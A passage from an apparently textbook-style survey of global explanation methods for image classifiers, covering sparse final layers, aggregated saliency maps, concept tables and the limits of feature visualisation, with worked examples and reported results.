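A new final layer can help explain the whole classifier as well as sharpen the map of one photograph. The weights in the logit formula are the same for every image, so the weights for "horse" already describe how the classifier combines its features in every "horse" decision. But a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet has 2,048 weights per class and about two million in the whole layer. Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, replaced the layer with a sparse one, in which most weights are exactly zero and each class uses only 20 to 30 features. A person can read such a layer one class at a time if they can work out what each feature responds to.

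### Fitting a sparse layer

Wong and colleagues freeze the backbone, compute the features of every training image, and rescale each feature to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. They then choose weights $w_{c,k}$ and constants $b_c$ that minimise

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L_{\text{CE}}\big(Wh^{(i)} + b,\ y^{(i)}\big) + \lambda\Big[\tfrac{1-\alpha}{2}\sum_{c,k} w_{c,k}^2 + \alpha\sum_{c,k}\lvert w_{c,k}\rvert\Big].$$

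The first term is the average cross-entropy over $N$ training images with features $h^{(i)}$ and labels $y^{(i)}$. The bracketed term is the elastic net penalty. Its absolute values drive small weights to exactly zero. Its squares tend to select strongly correlated features together, and they make the solution unique, which cross-entropy alone does not, because adding the same constant to every logit leaves it unchanged. $\alpha$ sets the balance between the absolute values and the squares, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the whole penalty.

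Nobody knows the right $\lambda$ in advance, so the procedure fits a series of 100 layers, called the regularisation path. The procedure starts at the smallest $\lambda$ that makes every weight zero and lowers $\lambda$ step by step to a thousandth of that value. Each fit starts from the previous solution. With Wong and colleagues' solver, the full path for ImageNet takes about six hours on one graphics card.

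A simplified case shows what happens along the path. Suppose three uncorrelated features respond to manes, lettering and grass, and their correlations with the label "horse" are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. With a squared-error loss and $\alpha = 1$, each weight is the correlation minus $\lambda$, or zero if that is negative:

| $\lambda$ | Mane | Lettering | Grass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.35 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
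| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

To pick one layer from the path, Wong and colleagues set aside 10% of the training images and kept the sparsest layer whose accuracy on them was within 5% of the best. This threshold is subjective, and it affects what an auditor can find. At $\lambda = 0.35$, the explanation of "horse" leaves out the lettering, and therefore the source tag, although the lettering's weight without a penalty is more than half that of the mane.

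The last step is to interpret the remaining features. Wong and colleagues take the test image that activates a feature most and apply LIME to that activation, instead of a class score, to mark the segments responsible for it. They also use feature visualisation, which synthesises an image that activates the feature strongly. For the class "quill", the sparse layer's features seemed to respond to feathery textures and to a glass bottle in the background.

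### Why not just read the largest weights?

One could skip the retraining and look only at the original layer's largest weights. Wong and colleagues checked how much of each classifier's accuracy on ImageNet the top ten features per class account for:

| Features used | Original layer | Sparse layer |
|---|---|---|
| All | 74.03% | 72.24% |
| Ten largest weights per class | 58.46% | 69.78% |
| All the others | 55.22% | 10.84% |

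The original classifier gets more than half of the images right without its ten most heavily weighted features, so a description of those ten leaves out much of what it relies on. With the sparse layer, the top ten features are nearly sufficient, and the classifier mostly fails without them. The sparse layer lowers accuracy by 1.8 percentage points, which seems an acceptable loss for this benefit. The top ten features are less sufficient for an adversarially trained ResNet-50, whose sparse layer reaches 59.99% accuracy with all its features but only 45.82% with the top ten.

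### Guessing the classifier's choice

Wong and colleagues also tested whether people could predict a classifier's behaviour from its features. They showed online annotators synthetic images for five features of one class, along with the features' weights, and asked which of three photographs matched best. The correct answer was the photograph to which the classifier gave the highest probability of that class. Annotators chose correctly 63.0% of the time for the sparse layer and 35.6% for the original one, compared with 33.3% expected from guessing.

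The annotators weren't told the name of the class, so they couldn't just look for a horse, for example. The three photographs came from fixed ranges of the classifier's ranking: the top 0.01% of test images, the 98th to 99th percentile, and the 90th to 95th. This made the wrong answers somewhat relevant to the class and about equally difficult for both layers. Annotators might still have guessed the class from the synthetic images and then searched for the object, but this can't fully explain their choices. When the correct photograph showed a different class, they still chose it 57.3% of the time with the sparse layer and 30.6% with the original.

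I have two reservations about how far this result generalizes. Wong and colleagues used an adversarially trained network because synthetic images for ordinary networks are often hard to interpret. Its sparse layer had an accuracy of 57.65% and about 39 features per class, so the 63.0% was not measured on the classifier with 72.24% accuracy. They also drew the five features at random from those whose weight was at least 5% of the largest. The original layer probably has many more such features, so five would represent a smaller part of its evidence. The study shows that people learn more from five features about a sparse layer than about the original one, but the original layer's features may be no harder to understand individually.

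### What the sparse layers revealed

To look for shortcuts, Wong and colleagues took 1,000 pairs of classes that share a feature in the final layer of an ordinary ResNet-50. For each class in a pair, annotators saw the three photographs that activated the feature most. The annotators said whether all six photographs had a pattern in common, described it, and judged whether it belonged to the object or its surroundings. Showing two classes helps because six photographs from one class, such as ballplayers, would have a lot in common besides whatever activates the feature.

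Annotators recognised a common pattern in 20% more cases with the sparse layer than with the original one. They attributed some of these patterns to the surroundings, such as chain-link fences for "ballplayer" and water for "snorkel". Wong and colleagues could consistently change the sparse classifier's prediction to "ballplayer" or "snorkel" by editing fences or water, respectively, into photographs of other classes.

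In 26% of the images that the adversarially trained network misclassified, setting a single feature to zero was enough to restore the correct answer. Annotators who saw these images without labels judged that the responsible feature's synthetic image matched the photograph in 70.7% of cases, against 16.6% for a randomly chosen feature. So the feature usually responded to something a person could also see. Classes that share many features are also more often confused with each other. For example, the network often confused piers and suspension bridges, and an auditor can look up which features the two classes share.

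### Does the deployed classifier have the same faults?

These findings describe the sparse classifier, which is usually not the one in use. The edited fences and water changed the original classifier's prediction only in some cases, and Wong and colleagues don't report how many. They do report figures for a model that detects toxic comments. Its sparse version treated words for religious groups as evidence that a comment was harmless, and adding "christianity" to toxic comments made it classify 74.4% of them as non-toxic. The original model classified 62.2% of the same edited comments as non-toxic. It mostly shared this fault, but other faults found in a sparse classifier may not be present in the original.

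A sparse layer is therefore a good way to find things to test in a deployed classifier. If the sparse "horse" weights include a feature for lettering, the auditor can paste tags into pictures and run the deployed classifier on them. The auditor learns much less if the weights don't include one, because the penalty may have removed it when other features predicted the label almost as well. The original layer may still use it.

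### Fitting the backbone to the layer

The alternative is to make the sparse classifier good enough to deploy. *Take 5* (Norrenbrock, Rudolph and Rosenhahn, 2023) reduces the final layer to 50 features in total and an average of five per class, on the grounds that people can keep only about five things in mind. Its SLDD-Model adds a loss term that rewards features for responding to different parts of the picture, and uses a version of Wong and colleagues' solver to select the features and weights. The final layer then stays fixed while the backbone adapts to it.

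This last step, adapting the backbone, raised the ImageNet accuracy of a ResNet-50 restricted to 50 features from 44.8% to 72.8%. The features must change considerably to produce that gain, so an SLDD-Model reveals even less about the original network than a sparse layer on a frozen backbone does.

Limiting the total number of features, as well as the number per class, makes classes share features. If each class could choose its five features from 2,048, many features would serve only one class, and the explanation of "horse" would be that the horse feature was active. With 50 features and 1,000 classes, each feature serves 100 classes on average and has to detect something they share.

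Norrenbrock, Rudolph and Rosenhahn (2023), in *Q-SENN*, simplify the weights as well. They keep only the largest ones and round them all to the same size, so that a feature counts for a class, against it, or not at all. They then alternate several times between computing the layer and fine-tuning the backbone. One of their tests uses bird photographs in which the background predicts the species during training but not at test time. An ordinary ResNet-50 classified 39.4% of them correctly, a five-feature layer on a frozen backbone 36.0%, the SLDD-Model 64.1%, and Q-SENN 67.3%. Sparse weights alone evidently don't stop a network from using a shortcut. Fine-tuning the backbone to a few shared features helped a lot, perhaps because a feature that serves many species can't depend on the background of one.

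Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues (2025), in *QPM*, go further and give every class exactly five features, all with a weight of 1 and no constant. An optimiser chooses which features to keep ($s_k = 1$) and which classes use them ($w_{c,k} = 1$) by maximising

$$\sum_{c,k} a_{c,k}\,w_{c,k}\,s_k \;-\; \sum_{k,l} r_{k,l}\,s_k s_l \;+\; \sum_k q_k s_k.$$

Here $a_{c,k}$ is the correlation between feature $k$ and class $c$, $r_{k,l}$ measures how similar features $k$ and $l$ are, and $q_k$ favours features that respond to a small area. No two classes may have the same five features.

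This makes classes very easy to compare. In one QPM, "Rottweiler" and "Doberman" share four features and differ only in one that responds to the head. The layer thus predicts that the classifier will struggle when the head is out of view, and it did label a Doberman with no visible head as a Rottweiler. The QPM paper compares the designs on a ResNet-50:

| Final layer | Features in total (ImageNet) | Accuracy, ImageNet | Accuracy, bird species |
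|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2,048 | 76.1% | 86.6% |
| Five per class, frozen backbone | 1,627 | 58.0% | 78.0% |
| SLDD-Model | 50 | 72.7% | 84.5% |
| Q-SENN | 50 | 74.3% | 84.7% |
| QPM | 50 | 74.2% | 85.1% |

A developer who can deploy a new classifier gives up about two points of accuracy for a final layer with five equal weights per class. This is a much better tradeoff than forcing five features onto a frozen backbone. *DINO-QPM* (2026) adapts the same procedure to visual foundation models, which are large backbones meant for many tasks.

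### Features with more than one meaning

A short list of features is a useful explanation only if someone can say what each feature represents. Norrenbrock and colleagues matched some SLDD features to bird colours and bill shapes, and one to aircraft with four engines, but others corresponded to no attribute in their data. For Q-SENN, they tried using CLIP to name features automatically. When they ranked 312 bird attributes by how well each fitted a feature according to human labels, CLIP's top choice came 43rd on average. This is far better than a random choice, which would average about 157th, but it isn't good enough to trust without checking. They acknowledge that only experiments with people can measure how understandable the model is.

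Some features may have no single name because they respond to several unrelated things. If 100 ImageNet classes use the same QPM feature, "horse" could share it with some classes because of hair and with others because of lettering. *MonoQPM* (Norrenbrock, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) splits such features without retraining the network. For the images that activate a feature, it records which units in the earlier layers were active, reduces each record to one number, and looks for clusters. Each cluster becomes a concept with its own list of classes.

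They tested the method on a mixture of bird and car photographs, where a feature used for both almost certainly has two meanings. The method separated the birds from the cars perfectly. On ImageNet, they produced lists of possible classes long enough to include the right one 88% of the time. Splitting the mixed features made these lists about a third shorter, which suggests that those features had been giving spurious support to unlikely classes.

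However, the reduction to one number uses the class labels, which makes it easier to separate birds from cars. MonoQPM also uses the class with the highest logit to decide which of a feature's concepts is present. If that class is "horse", MonoQPM treats the shared feature as whichever concept belongs to "horse". The concept therefore isn't independent evidence of why the model predicted "horse".

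### Linear weights on a map

Sun, Woerner and colleagues (2024), in *Attri-Net*, avoid unnamed features by putting the linear layer on top of saliency maps. Their classifier looks for several findings in a chest X-ray, such as an enlarged heart. For each finding $c$, a generator network proposes changes $M_c(x)$ that would make the X-ray $x$ look as if the finding were absent. A second network learns to distinguish the edited X-rays from real ones without the finding, and the generator learns to fool it. A penalty keeps the changes small. The classifier then computes

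$$P_c = \sigma\Big(b_c + \sum_i w_{c,i}\,\tilde{M}_{c,i}(x)\Big),$$

where $\tilde{M}_c$ is a reduced copy of the map and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid. An X-ray with an enlarged heart needs large changes to look normal, and a healthy one needs hardly any, so a linear classifier can tell them apart.

The map multiplied by its weights explains one decision. During training, the model also learns a typical map for each finding, and Sun and colleagues display this map next to the weights as the global explanation. They report that on X-rays with artificially added shortcuts, this display revealed which ones the model had learned.

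The weights show exactly how a map becomes a prediction, but not why the generator, itself a deep network, changed one region and not another. The typical map also depends on the images being alike. An average can show the heart clearly because it is in roughly the same place in most chest X-rays. Lapuschkin and colleagues learned little from averaging their ship maps because the parts of a ship appear in different places from one image to the next.

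## Combining many maps into a global account

Averaging maps pixel by pixel works better for chest X-rays than for photographs of ships, so researchers have also tried other methods, such as sorting maps into groups or averaging the scores of all pixels that show the same thing. Unlike replacing the final layer with a sparse one, these methods describe the network in use because they leave it unchanged. They might also show the auditor how many "horse" decisions depend on the source tag.

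### Averaging where images line up

*Global explainability in aligned image modalities* (Engelmann, Storkey and Bernabeu, 2021) calls a type of image aligned if each pixel position shows about the same part of the object in every picture. Software can align brain scans by fitting them to a common frame. Wide-angle photographs of the retina are nearly aligned already and need only the right eyes mirrored. The average of 1,714 such photographs still shows the optic disc, the bright spot where the optic nerve is.

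Engelmann and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-18 to detect three eye diseases and made Grad-CAM maps of its decisions. For each disease $l$, they averaged the maps $E_l(x_i)$ of the $n_l$ images that really show it, and weighted each map by the predicted probability:

$$E_l = \frac{1}{n_l}\sum_{i=1}^{n_l} P_l(x_i)\,E_l(x_i).$$

The weights reduce the influence of images in which the network hardly detected the disease, because the maps for those images are very noisy. The average excludes images of healthy eyes that the network wrongly flags, although a shortcut may be easiest to see in those mistakes.

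The average maps mostly match what doctors know. Glaucoma damages the optic nerve, and its map is concentrated around the optic disc. The map for diabetic retinopathy also centres on the disc but covers more of the retina. Retinal detachment is most common in the part of the retina that appears at the upper right, and its map is brightest there. However, it also has high scores in the bottom right corner of the picture, where no retina is visible.

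To check the maps, Engelmann and colleagues averaged the three and erased the lowest-scoring regions from every image, in steps of 5%. They measured performance by the AUC, the chance that the network scores a random image with the disease above a random one without it, which is 0.5 for guessing. With half of each image erased, the AUCs had barely fallen, and the highest-scoring 5% alone gave more than 0.8 for glaucoma. They then started from blank images and restored the lowest-scoring regions first. The lowest-scoring 5% alone gave AUCs of 0.6 to 0.7, although these regions show no retina. Something at the edges of the images apparently predicts disease.

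The erasing test is weaker evidence that the maps are right. The retina fills the middle of the picture, so a simple edge-to-centre ranking might have done nearly as well. The study doesn't test this.

An average also hides how much the maps differ. Suppose a region has ten cells. If every map gives each cell 0.1, the average is 0.1 everywhere. If every map instead gives one cell 1 and the rest 0, and each cell gets the 1 equally often across images, the average is again 0.1 everywhere. The variance of each cell's score is 0 in the first case and 0.09 in the second. Engelmann and colleagues suggest reporting a measure of spread for this reason, but they didn't try it.

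### Sorting maps into strategies

Spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy, sorts the maps into groups first. Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced it in the same study that describes the horse classifier. They compute LRP maps for all the images of a class, shrink each map to 20 × 20 cells, and link it to the maps most similar to it. In the basic form of the method, $w_{ij}$ is 1 if maps $i$ and $j$ are linked and 0 if not. These numbers form a matrix $W$, and a second matrix $D$ has each map's number of links on its diagonal. The eigenvalues of

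$$L = D - W$$

then show how many groups there are. If the linked maps fall into $m$ entirely separate groups, exactly $m$ eigenvalues are zero. Real groups usually touch, so one looks for a few eigenvalues near zero followed by a jump, called an eigengap.

For example, suppose two of four maps highlight the horse and the other two highlight the tag. If links exist only within each pair, the eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2 and 2. Adding a weak link of weight 0.1 between one map from each pair changes them to 0, 0.10, 2 and 2.10. The jump still comes after the second eigenvalue, which indicates two groups. A clustering algorithm then assigns each map to a group, and a person looks at the groups.

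For the older, non-convolutional horse classifier, SpRAy found four groups of maps. One group highlights the horse and rider, and another highlights wooden hurdles and other things found at riding events. The other two highlight the source tag, one in portrait images and one in landscape images. The deep network's maps for "horse" formed a single group. Clustering the photographs themselves only sorted them by colour and layout, so the maps were necessary to find the tag.

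Lapuschkin and colleagues already knew about the tag from looking at individual maps, so this result shows only that SpRAy can recover a known fault. Their result for aeroplanes is more impressive because SpRAy found something they had missed when they looked through maps for all 20 classes by hand. The deep network accepts only square pictures, so they had padded the others by repeating the pixels at the border. For aeroplanes, the padding is mostly blue sky. SpRAy found a group of aeroplane maps that highlight the padding, and changing the padding method strongly affected the network's output.

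The two groups for the tag also reveal a weakness, because the classifier does the same thing in both. The tag probably lands in different cells when a wide picture and an upright one are shrunk to the same square. Hinns and Martens (2025), in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, argue that SpRAy groups maps mainly by position. They expect that a watermark placed in random corners would produce a separate group for each corner. Clustering relevance scores from a deeper layer partly fixes this, because different patterns tend to activate different feature maps there.

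Other researchers have adapted the final steps. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) uses the eigenvectors to plot the maps as points on a plane, where a person can look for groups by eye. *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* (2025) averages the maps within each group of brain scans. Averaging works here because the scans are aligned, and doing it within each group avoids blending different strategies.

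### An independent test of SpRAy

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, used SpRAy to label which training images contain a shortcut, because many methods for repairing a classifier need such labels. They trained ResNet-18s on nine datasets, most with only 1,000 images, and couldn't get usable labels for four of the datasets.

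The table shows the sets in which the shortcut agreed with the class in 98% of pictures, so each class had 10 exceptions among its 500 pictures. Each figure is the share of the pictures SpRAy labelled as exceptions that really were exceptions.

| Classes | Shortcut | First class | Second class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark or bright square | Brightness of the background | 100% | 82% |
| Not smiling or smiling | Boldness of a watermark | 20% | 58% |
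| Healthy or cancerous tissue | Colour cast from the hospital | no usable labels | 73% |
| Not blond or blond | Gender | no usable labels | no usable labels |

The 20% means that only 6 of the 30 unsmiling faces SpRAy picked out as having a bold watermark actually had one. Even these results required a lot of manual work. Automatic clustering almost never gave usable labels, so Delzer and Bender tried many settings, plotted the maps and outlined the groups by hand. They doubt that someone who didn't already know about the shortcut could have found the same groups.

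The conditions were harder than in the horse study. A group of 10 pictures is very small, and every face had a watermark that varied only in boldness, whereas a horse picture either has a tag or doesn't. The poor results don't contradict the earlier success, but they suggest that the horse tag was an easy case.

Some of SpRAy's failures here might have been useful to an auditor. In the tissue images, it grouped pictures by a black bar that covered part of a few of them, all of which happened to be in the healthy class. In the hair-colour images, it often grouped faces by background colour. The networks may well have used both features, though neither was the shortcut that Delzer and Bender wanted to label.

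### Averaging over a named region

If the auditor already suspects something, there is no need to look for groups. Pfau, Young and colleagues (2019), in *Global Saliency*, studied photographs of skin lesions on which doctors had drawn ink marks to show where to take a biopsy. They trained a segmentation network, which labels each pixel by what it shows, to find the ink. Let $A(x)$ be the set of ink pixels in photograph $x$, and $g_p(x)$ the saliency score of pixel $p$. The mean saliency of the ink is

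$$m(x) = \frac{1}{|A(x)|}\sum_{p \in A(x)} g_p(x).$$

Peak saliency is the share of the highest-scoring pixels, $T(x)$, that are ink:

$$n(x) = \frac{|T(x) \cap A(x)|}{|T(x)|}.$$

Pfau and colleagues took the top 2% of pixels as $T(x)$. Averaging either quantity over many photographs gives what they call global saliency, for the whole dataset or for one class.

Averaging scores over photographs requires them to mean the same thing in each one, and completeness helps with this. Suppose the network's output is 10 for one photograph and 1 for another. In a complete map, a total ink score of 0.5 is 5% of the output for the first photograph and half of it for the second, and both totals are in units of the output. If a program instead rescales each map to run from 0 to 1, a score of 0.8 only means that the pixel is near the top of its own map, so the average of such scores has no clear meaning.

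The study used competitive gradient times input, whose scores add up to the output only approximately, and Grad-CAM, whose scores don't. Pfau and colleagues therefore standardised the scores across each dataset. Peak saliency avoids the problem because it uses only the ranking of pixels within a photograph. However, if the scores are random, the expected peak saliency is the share of the photograph covered by ink, so a class with more ink per photograph would get a higher value even if ink had no effect on the network's output.

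### Ink on skin lesions

The dataset contains 12,563 photographs in seven classes. In the baseline training set, the share of photographs with ink ranges from 48% for ordinary moles to 76% for actinic keratosis (rough, sun-damaged skin). Pfau and colleagues also made an "unbiased" training set, with ink in 66% of the photographs in every class, and an "ink-only" set, with ink in all of them. The networks they trained on the three sets performed about equally well (average AUCs of 0.757, 0.746 and 0.753), so one could not tell from the usual performance figures whether ink affects the networks' predictions differently.

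They proposed two tests of whether global saliency is valid. One is whether it tracks bias in the training data. If a network learns to associate ink with some classes, the saliency of ink should vary more between classes than in a network trained on data without that association. The variance was lower with the unbiased training set (0.003 versus 0.007), but the difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.33).

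In the baseline network, ink saliency was highest for melanoma, and possibly for moles and seborrheic keratosis, a harmless growth. This is also puzzling, because these three classes have the lowest shares of ink in the baseline training set, so a network that had merely learned which classes come with ink should treat it as evidence against them. Pfau and colleagues suggest that ink looks like dark skin pigment, which fits these classes better, but they note that this needs further experiments.

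The other test is whether ink saliency predicts mistakes. Pfau and colleagues sorted the validation photographs by ink saliency and measured accuracy on the lowest 10%, then the lowest 20%, and so on. For melanoma and seborrheic keratosis, accuracy rose as they included photographs with more ink saliency (Kendall's τ = 0.81, where 1 would mean a rise at every step). For the other classes, it fell (τ = −0.89). One would expect this if the network treats ink as evidence for those two diseases, since ink would then raise accuracy on patients who have one of them and lower it on the rest.

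Both correlations have P-values below 0.0001, but these exaggerate the strength of the evidence, because each set of photographs contains all the previous ones and so the accuracies can't vary independently. In a preliminary analysis of all the classes together, two of the four combinations of saliency method and averaging formula didn't predict mistakes. The combination that predicted them best, competitive gradient times input with peak saliency, was also the one that failed to track the bias in the training data, so an auditor would choose a different method depending on which test they used.

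Pfau and colleagues also ran a check that doesn't depend on saliency maps. They replaced everything except the ink with the photograph's average colour, which removes the lesion. The baseline network still gave the same prediction for 52% of the photographs, while the unbiased one switched to "Other" for 79%. The two figures measure slightly different things, but they suggest that the baseline network relies more on ink. A network trained only on such photographs reached 28% accuracy, no better than always guessing the most common class, so the appearance of the ink apparently doesn't reveal the disease.

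### Tables of named parts

Hinns and Martens give the example of a global saliency of 15 for ink, which is hard to interpret without knowing the value for the lesion, or for the same ink in another network. They therefore score many parts of each picture.

Their earlier method, in *Exposing Image Classifier Shortcuts with Counterfactual Frequency (CoF) Tables* (2024), does this without saliency maps. A program edits one named part of a picture at a time, such as the grass, and checks whether the predicted class changes. The table lists how often this happens for each named part across many pictures. It records the classifier's actual behaviour but omits parts that raise the score without deciding the outcome. Some pictures yield no result because no edit changes the class, and the repeated predictions take time. Hinns and Martens also report that simple edits such as blurring often work poorly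 with large modern networks.

Segment Attribution Tables, introduced in 2025, use saliency maps. A segmentation model is given the names of parts, such as "mane" and "hooves", and finds those parts in each picture. A program then averages the saliency scores within each part and takes the absolute value of each average, so positive and negative scores within a part cancel. Each picture gets a table of parts with their mean scores and ranks, and the program combines these tables into one for the class.

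A part that is missing from some pictures can enter the combined table in two ways. Relative aggregation averages its score over only the pictures that contain it. Absolute aggregation counts it as zero in all the others. Suppose a watermark appears in 5 of 100 pictures, with a mean saliency of 0.20, while a mane appears in all of them with 0.05:

| Part | Relative | Absolute |
|---|---|---|
| Watermark | 0.20 | 5 × 0.20 / 100 = 0.01 |
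| Mane | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Relative aggregation measures how strongly a part counts when it is present, while absolute aggregation measures how much it counts across the whole class. The watermark scores four times as high as the mane under relative aggregation but only a fifth as high under absolute aggregation. An auditor looking for rare shortcuts needs the relative score and the number of images it is based on, because otherwise a part could rank first on a single outlier.

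Absolute aggregation hides rare parts even more when it uses ranks, because a part missing from a picture ranks one place below all the parts that are present. If the other 95 pictures each contain 11 parts, the watermark ranks twelfth in all of them. Its average rank is then 11.45, even if it ranks first in the five pictures that contain it.

### Chihuahuas, climbers and a planted watermark

Hinns and Martens first applied the tables to a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet, using 100 pictures each of Chihuahuas, fire engines and zebras. They asked ChatGPT for twelve typical parts of each class and edited the lists. For Chihuahuas, the highest-ranked parts are all on the face, and the eyes rank first. This is plausible because most of the dogs in these pictures face the camera.

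Six saliency methods produced largely similar rankings for the Chihuahuas, but Hinns and Martens warn that this similarity can be misleading. The rankings come from absolute aggregation, so parts that the segmentation model finds often will rank high with any saliency method. The similarity may therefore reflect the segmentation more than the classifier.

They also used pictures of people performing six actions. Each action has a typical setting in the training pictures, such as a rock wall for climbing, and different settings in the test pictures. They trained one network on the original training pictures and another on a mixture that included some of the test pictures. In the three classes they show, the person had more saliency in the second network, and rocks and water generally had less. But the person was the most influential part in only one of the six tables. They also trained the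 second network with random cropping and flipping, so the mixture may not account for the whole difference.

In the most informative experiment, Hinns and Martens planted a known shortcut. They trained networks to tell horses from zebras and added watermarks, in random corners, to varying shares of the zebra pictures. To measure the effect, they compared accuracy on clean test pictures with accuracy on a version in which every zebra picture had a watermark.

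The watermark stood out clearly in the tables once about 15% of the zebras in the training set had one. Accuracy remained fairly stable until the share passed 25%, when it differed by 3.6 percentage points between the two test sets. The tables revealed the shortcut before it had much effect on accuracy. At the extreme, the network called every picture with a watermark a zebra and every other picture a horse. It therefore classified all of the watermarked test set and half of the clean one correctly. The tables used the same test pictures for every network, so the result can't simply be due to the watermark's contrast, which would have produced high scores for all the networks.

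The test made the shortcut easier to find in two ways, though. Every zebra picture that went into the tables had a watermark, and the researchers had put "watermark" on the list of parts, in place of "neck".

### What more maps cannot repair

Averaging reduces errors that vary randomly from map to map, but not errors that all the maps share. Suppose a saliency method scores lettering 0.02 too high in every picture, plus a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1. Averaging 100 maps reduces that standard deviation to 0.01, and averaging 10,000 reduces it to 0.001, but the shared error of 0.02 remains.

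Saliency methods could easily have errors of this kind. Hinns and Martens widened each part by two pixels because the maps tended to score its edges highest. If a method highlights edges whatever the classifier uses, eyes, stripes and lettering will rank high in every table. If cross-entropy training has added the same irrelevant term to every logit, that term enters the maps of every class. When the error is the same for each network, comparing networks on the same pictures reduces the problem because the error cancels in the difference.

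The results also depend on the segmentation. Hinns and Martens mention that a segmentation model can give wrong labels, miss parts, or mark whole objects when the user wanted their parts. These errors can be systematic. If the model finds only bold watermarks, for example, the relative score will average over the pictures in which the watermark is most likely to matter. Pfau and colleagues judged by eye that their ink masks were as good as a person's for 95% of photographs, but they had no hand-drawn masks for comparison.

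Scale is also a problem when comparing networks. If two networks have similar outputs, their complete maps should have similar totals. Pfau and colleagues found no significant difference between the outputs of their unbiased and ink-only networks (P = 0.67), but a significant one between the saliency scores (P < 0.0001). They concluded that researchers must normalise each network's scores separately.

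Lapuschkin and colleagues used a simple ratio for this purpose, in a study of networks that play the video game *Breakout*:

$$r = \frac{\text{relevance on the object}}{\text{total relevance}} \cdot \frac{\text{area of the picture}}{\text{area of the object}}.$$

An object with $r = 1$ has the same relevance per pixel as the whole picture, and doubling every score leaves $r$ unchanged. For photographs, the ratio was the average positive score outside an object's bounding box divided by the average positive score inside it. The older classifier relied more on surroundings than the deep network did, but the deep network also used a lot of context for chairs, dining tables and sofas, which often appear together. Such ratios solve the problem of scale, but they describe only how a network divides up its relevance, so the ratio for ink can rise either because the ink matters more or because the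 lesion matters less.

Finally, a table can only contain parts that a person or a segmentation model has named. Nobody would have listed the padding around aeroplane pictures, and a model trained to find objects would probably not have marked it. SpRAy and aligned averages can point to such regions, but a person must then work out what they contain. A simple safeguard is to add a row to the table for all the pixels outside the named parts. The row should record their total score as well as their mean, because a small tag in a large unnamed area would hardly affect the mean.

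## Global explanations from class images and concepts

A table of named parts can only include things that occupy a region of the picture, so it leaves out properties such as "striped" or "old", which a classifier may well rely on. Some global methods avoid this limit because they don't start from pixel scores. One synthesises a picture that the classifier scores very highly for a class. Another measures how the class score responds to a concept, a human-recognisable property that corresponds to a direction or unit in the network's features.

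### Optimising a picture

The synthetic goose of 2013 is an approximate solution to

$$\max_x\ S_c(x) - \lambda R(x),$$

where $S_c$ is the logit for "goose" and $R$ is a penalty on unnatural pictures. An optimiser starts with a blank or random picture, computes the slope of the logit for every pixel, moves all the pixels slightly in the direction that raises the logit, and repeats. Replacing $S_c$ with the activation of a single unit, such as one feature map, gives the feature visualisations that Wong and colleagues used to interpret their sparse layers.

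The penalty is necessary because networks work reliably only on pictures like their training images. In *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers*, which describes a team's work at Oregon State University, Li (2021) explains that an unconstrained optimiser can easily find changes too small to see that alter a prediction. A class image without a penalty therefore tends to look like static, despite its very high logit.

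Simonyan and colleagues penalised the sum of the squared pixel values, which stops the values from growing without limit. A smoothness penalty uses the differences between neighbouring pixels instead. For example, the rows (1, −1, 1, −1) and (1, 1, −1, −1) both have a sum of squares of 4, but their squared differences sum to 12 and 4, so only the smoothness penalty favours the second row. Such penalties make class images easier to recognise, but some of what looks natural in the goose then comes from the penalty rather than the network.

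### Why class images can mislead

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) showed in *Don't trust your eyes* that a class image can be completely unrelated to how the network treats photographs. They added a small circuit to a trained network. Let $F$ be a unit that responds to feathers, $D$ a unit that responds to doughnuts, and $E$ a detector that outputs 1 for photographs and 0 for synthetic pictures. With a large constant $k$, the circuit amounts to

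$$A = \text{ReLU}(D - kE) + \text{ReLU}\big(F - k(1-E)\big).$$

For a photograph, the first term is zero and $A$ equals $F$. During optimisation, $E$ is 0, so $A$ equals $D$ and the optimiser produces an image of a doughnut. Geirhos and colleagues used this method to replace the class images of a whole final layer, and could make them show the *Mona Lisa*. The network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. Another of their methods needs no detector and adds units that are inactive for natural images but switch on at the much higher activations that optimisation produces. This made all 512 units in one layer of a ResNet-50 yield nearly the same picture without changing the network's accuracy.

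A developer could use such tricks to deceive an outside auditor, but most networks contain no deliberate sabotage. To test an ordinary network, Geirhos and colleagues compared the activations that class images and photographs produce in each layer. They scaled similarity to average 1 for two photographs of the same class and 0 for two photographs of different classes. In roughly the first two thirds of the layers, class images were about as similar to photographs of their own class as to photographs of any other class. The similarity rose only in the last third.

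Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisation doesn't explain how networks process natural images. Their evidence is strong for the method they tested and the network they used, Inception-V1. Some difference in how the network processes class images and photographs is expected, because a picture full of overlapping beaks has different edges and colours from a photograph of a goose on a lake. But the processing also differs in middle layers that are supposed to detect parts of objects, where a good class image should resemble a photograph.

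Geirhos and colleagues also proved that even perfect optimisation can reveal little about a unit. For inputs between 0 and 1, the units $0.9x_1 + 0.1x_2$ and $0.1x_1 + 0.9x_2$ both have their maximum of 1 at (1, 1) and their minimum of 0 at (0, 0), but at (1, 0) the first returns 0.9 and the second 0.1. So a class image might show that both manes and lettering raise the "horse" logit, but not which matters more. For neural networks in general, no method of predicting a unit's output from its two extreme images is guaranteed to do better than always guessing the midpoint between its highest and lowest output. This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show that class images of trained networks are usually uninformative. They recommend using class images to suggest hypotheses rather than to confirm them, and always alongside real photographs.

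### Testing a concept

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) presents testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), a method that lets the user choose the concept. The user collects pictures that show the concept, sometimes as few as 30, and a set of random pictures. TCAV runs both sets through the network, records the activations at a chosen layer, and trains a linear classifier to separate them. The concept activation vector $v$ is the unit vector that is perpendicular to the boundary between the two sets and points towards the concept side.

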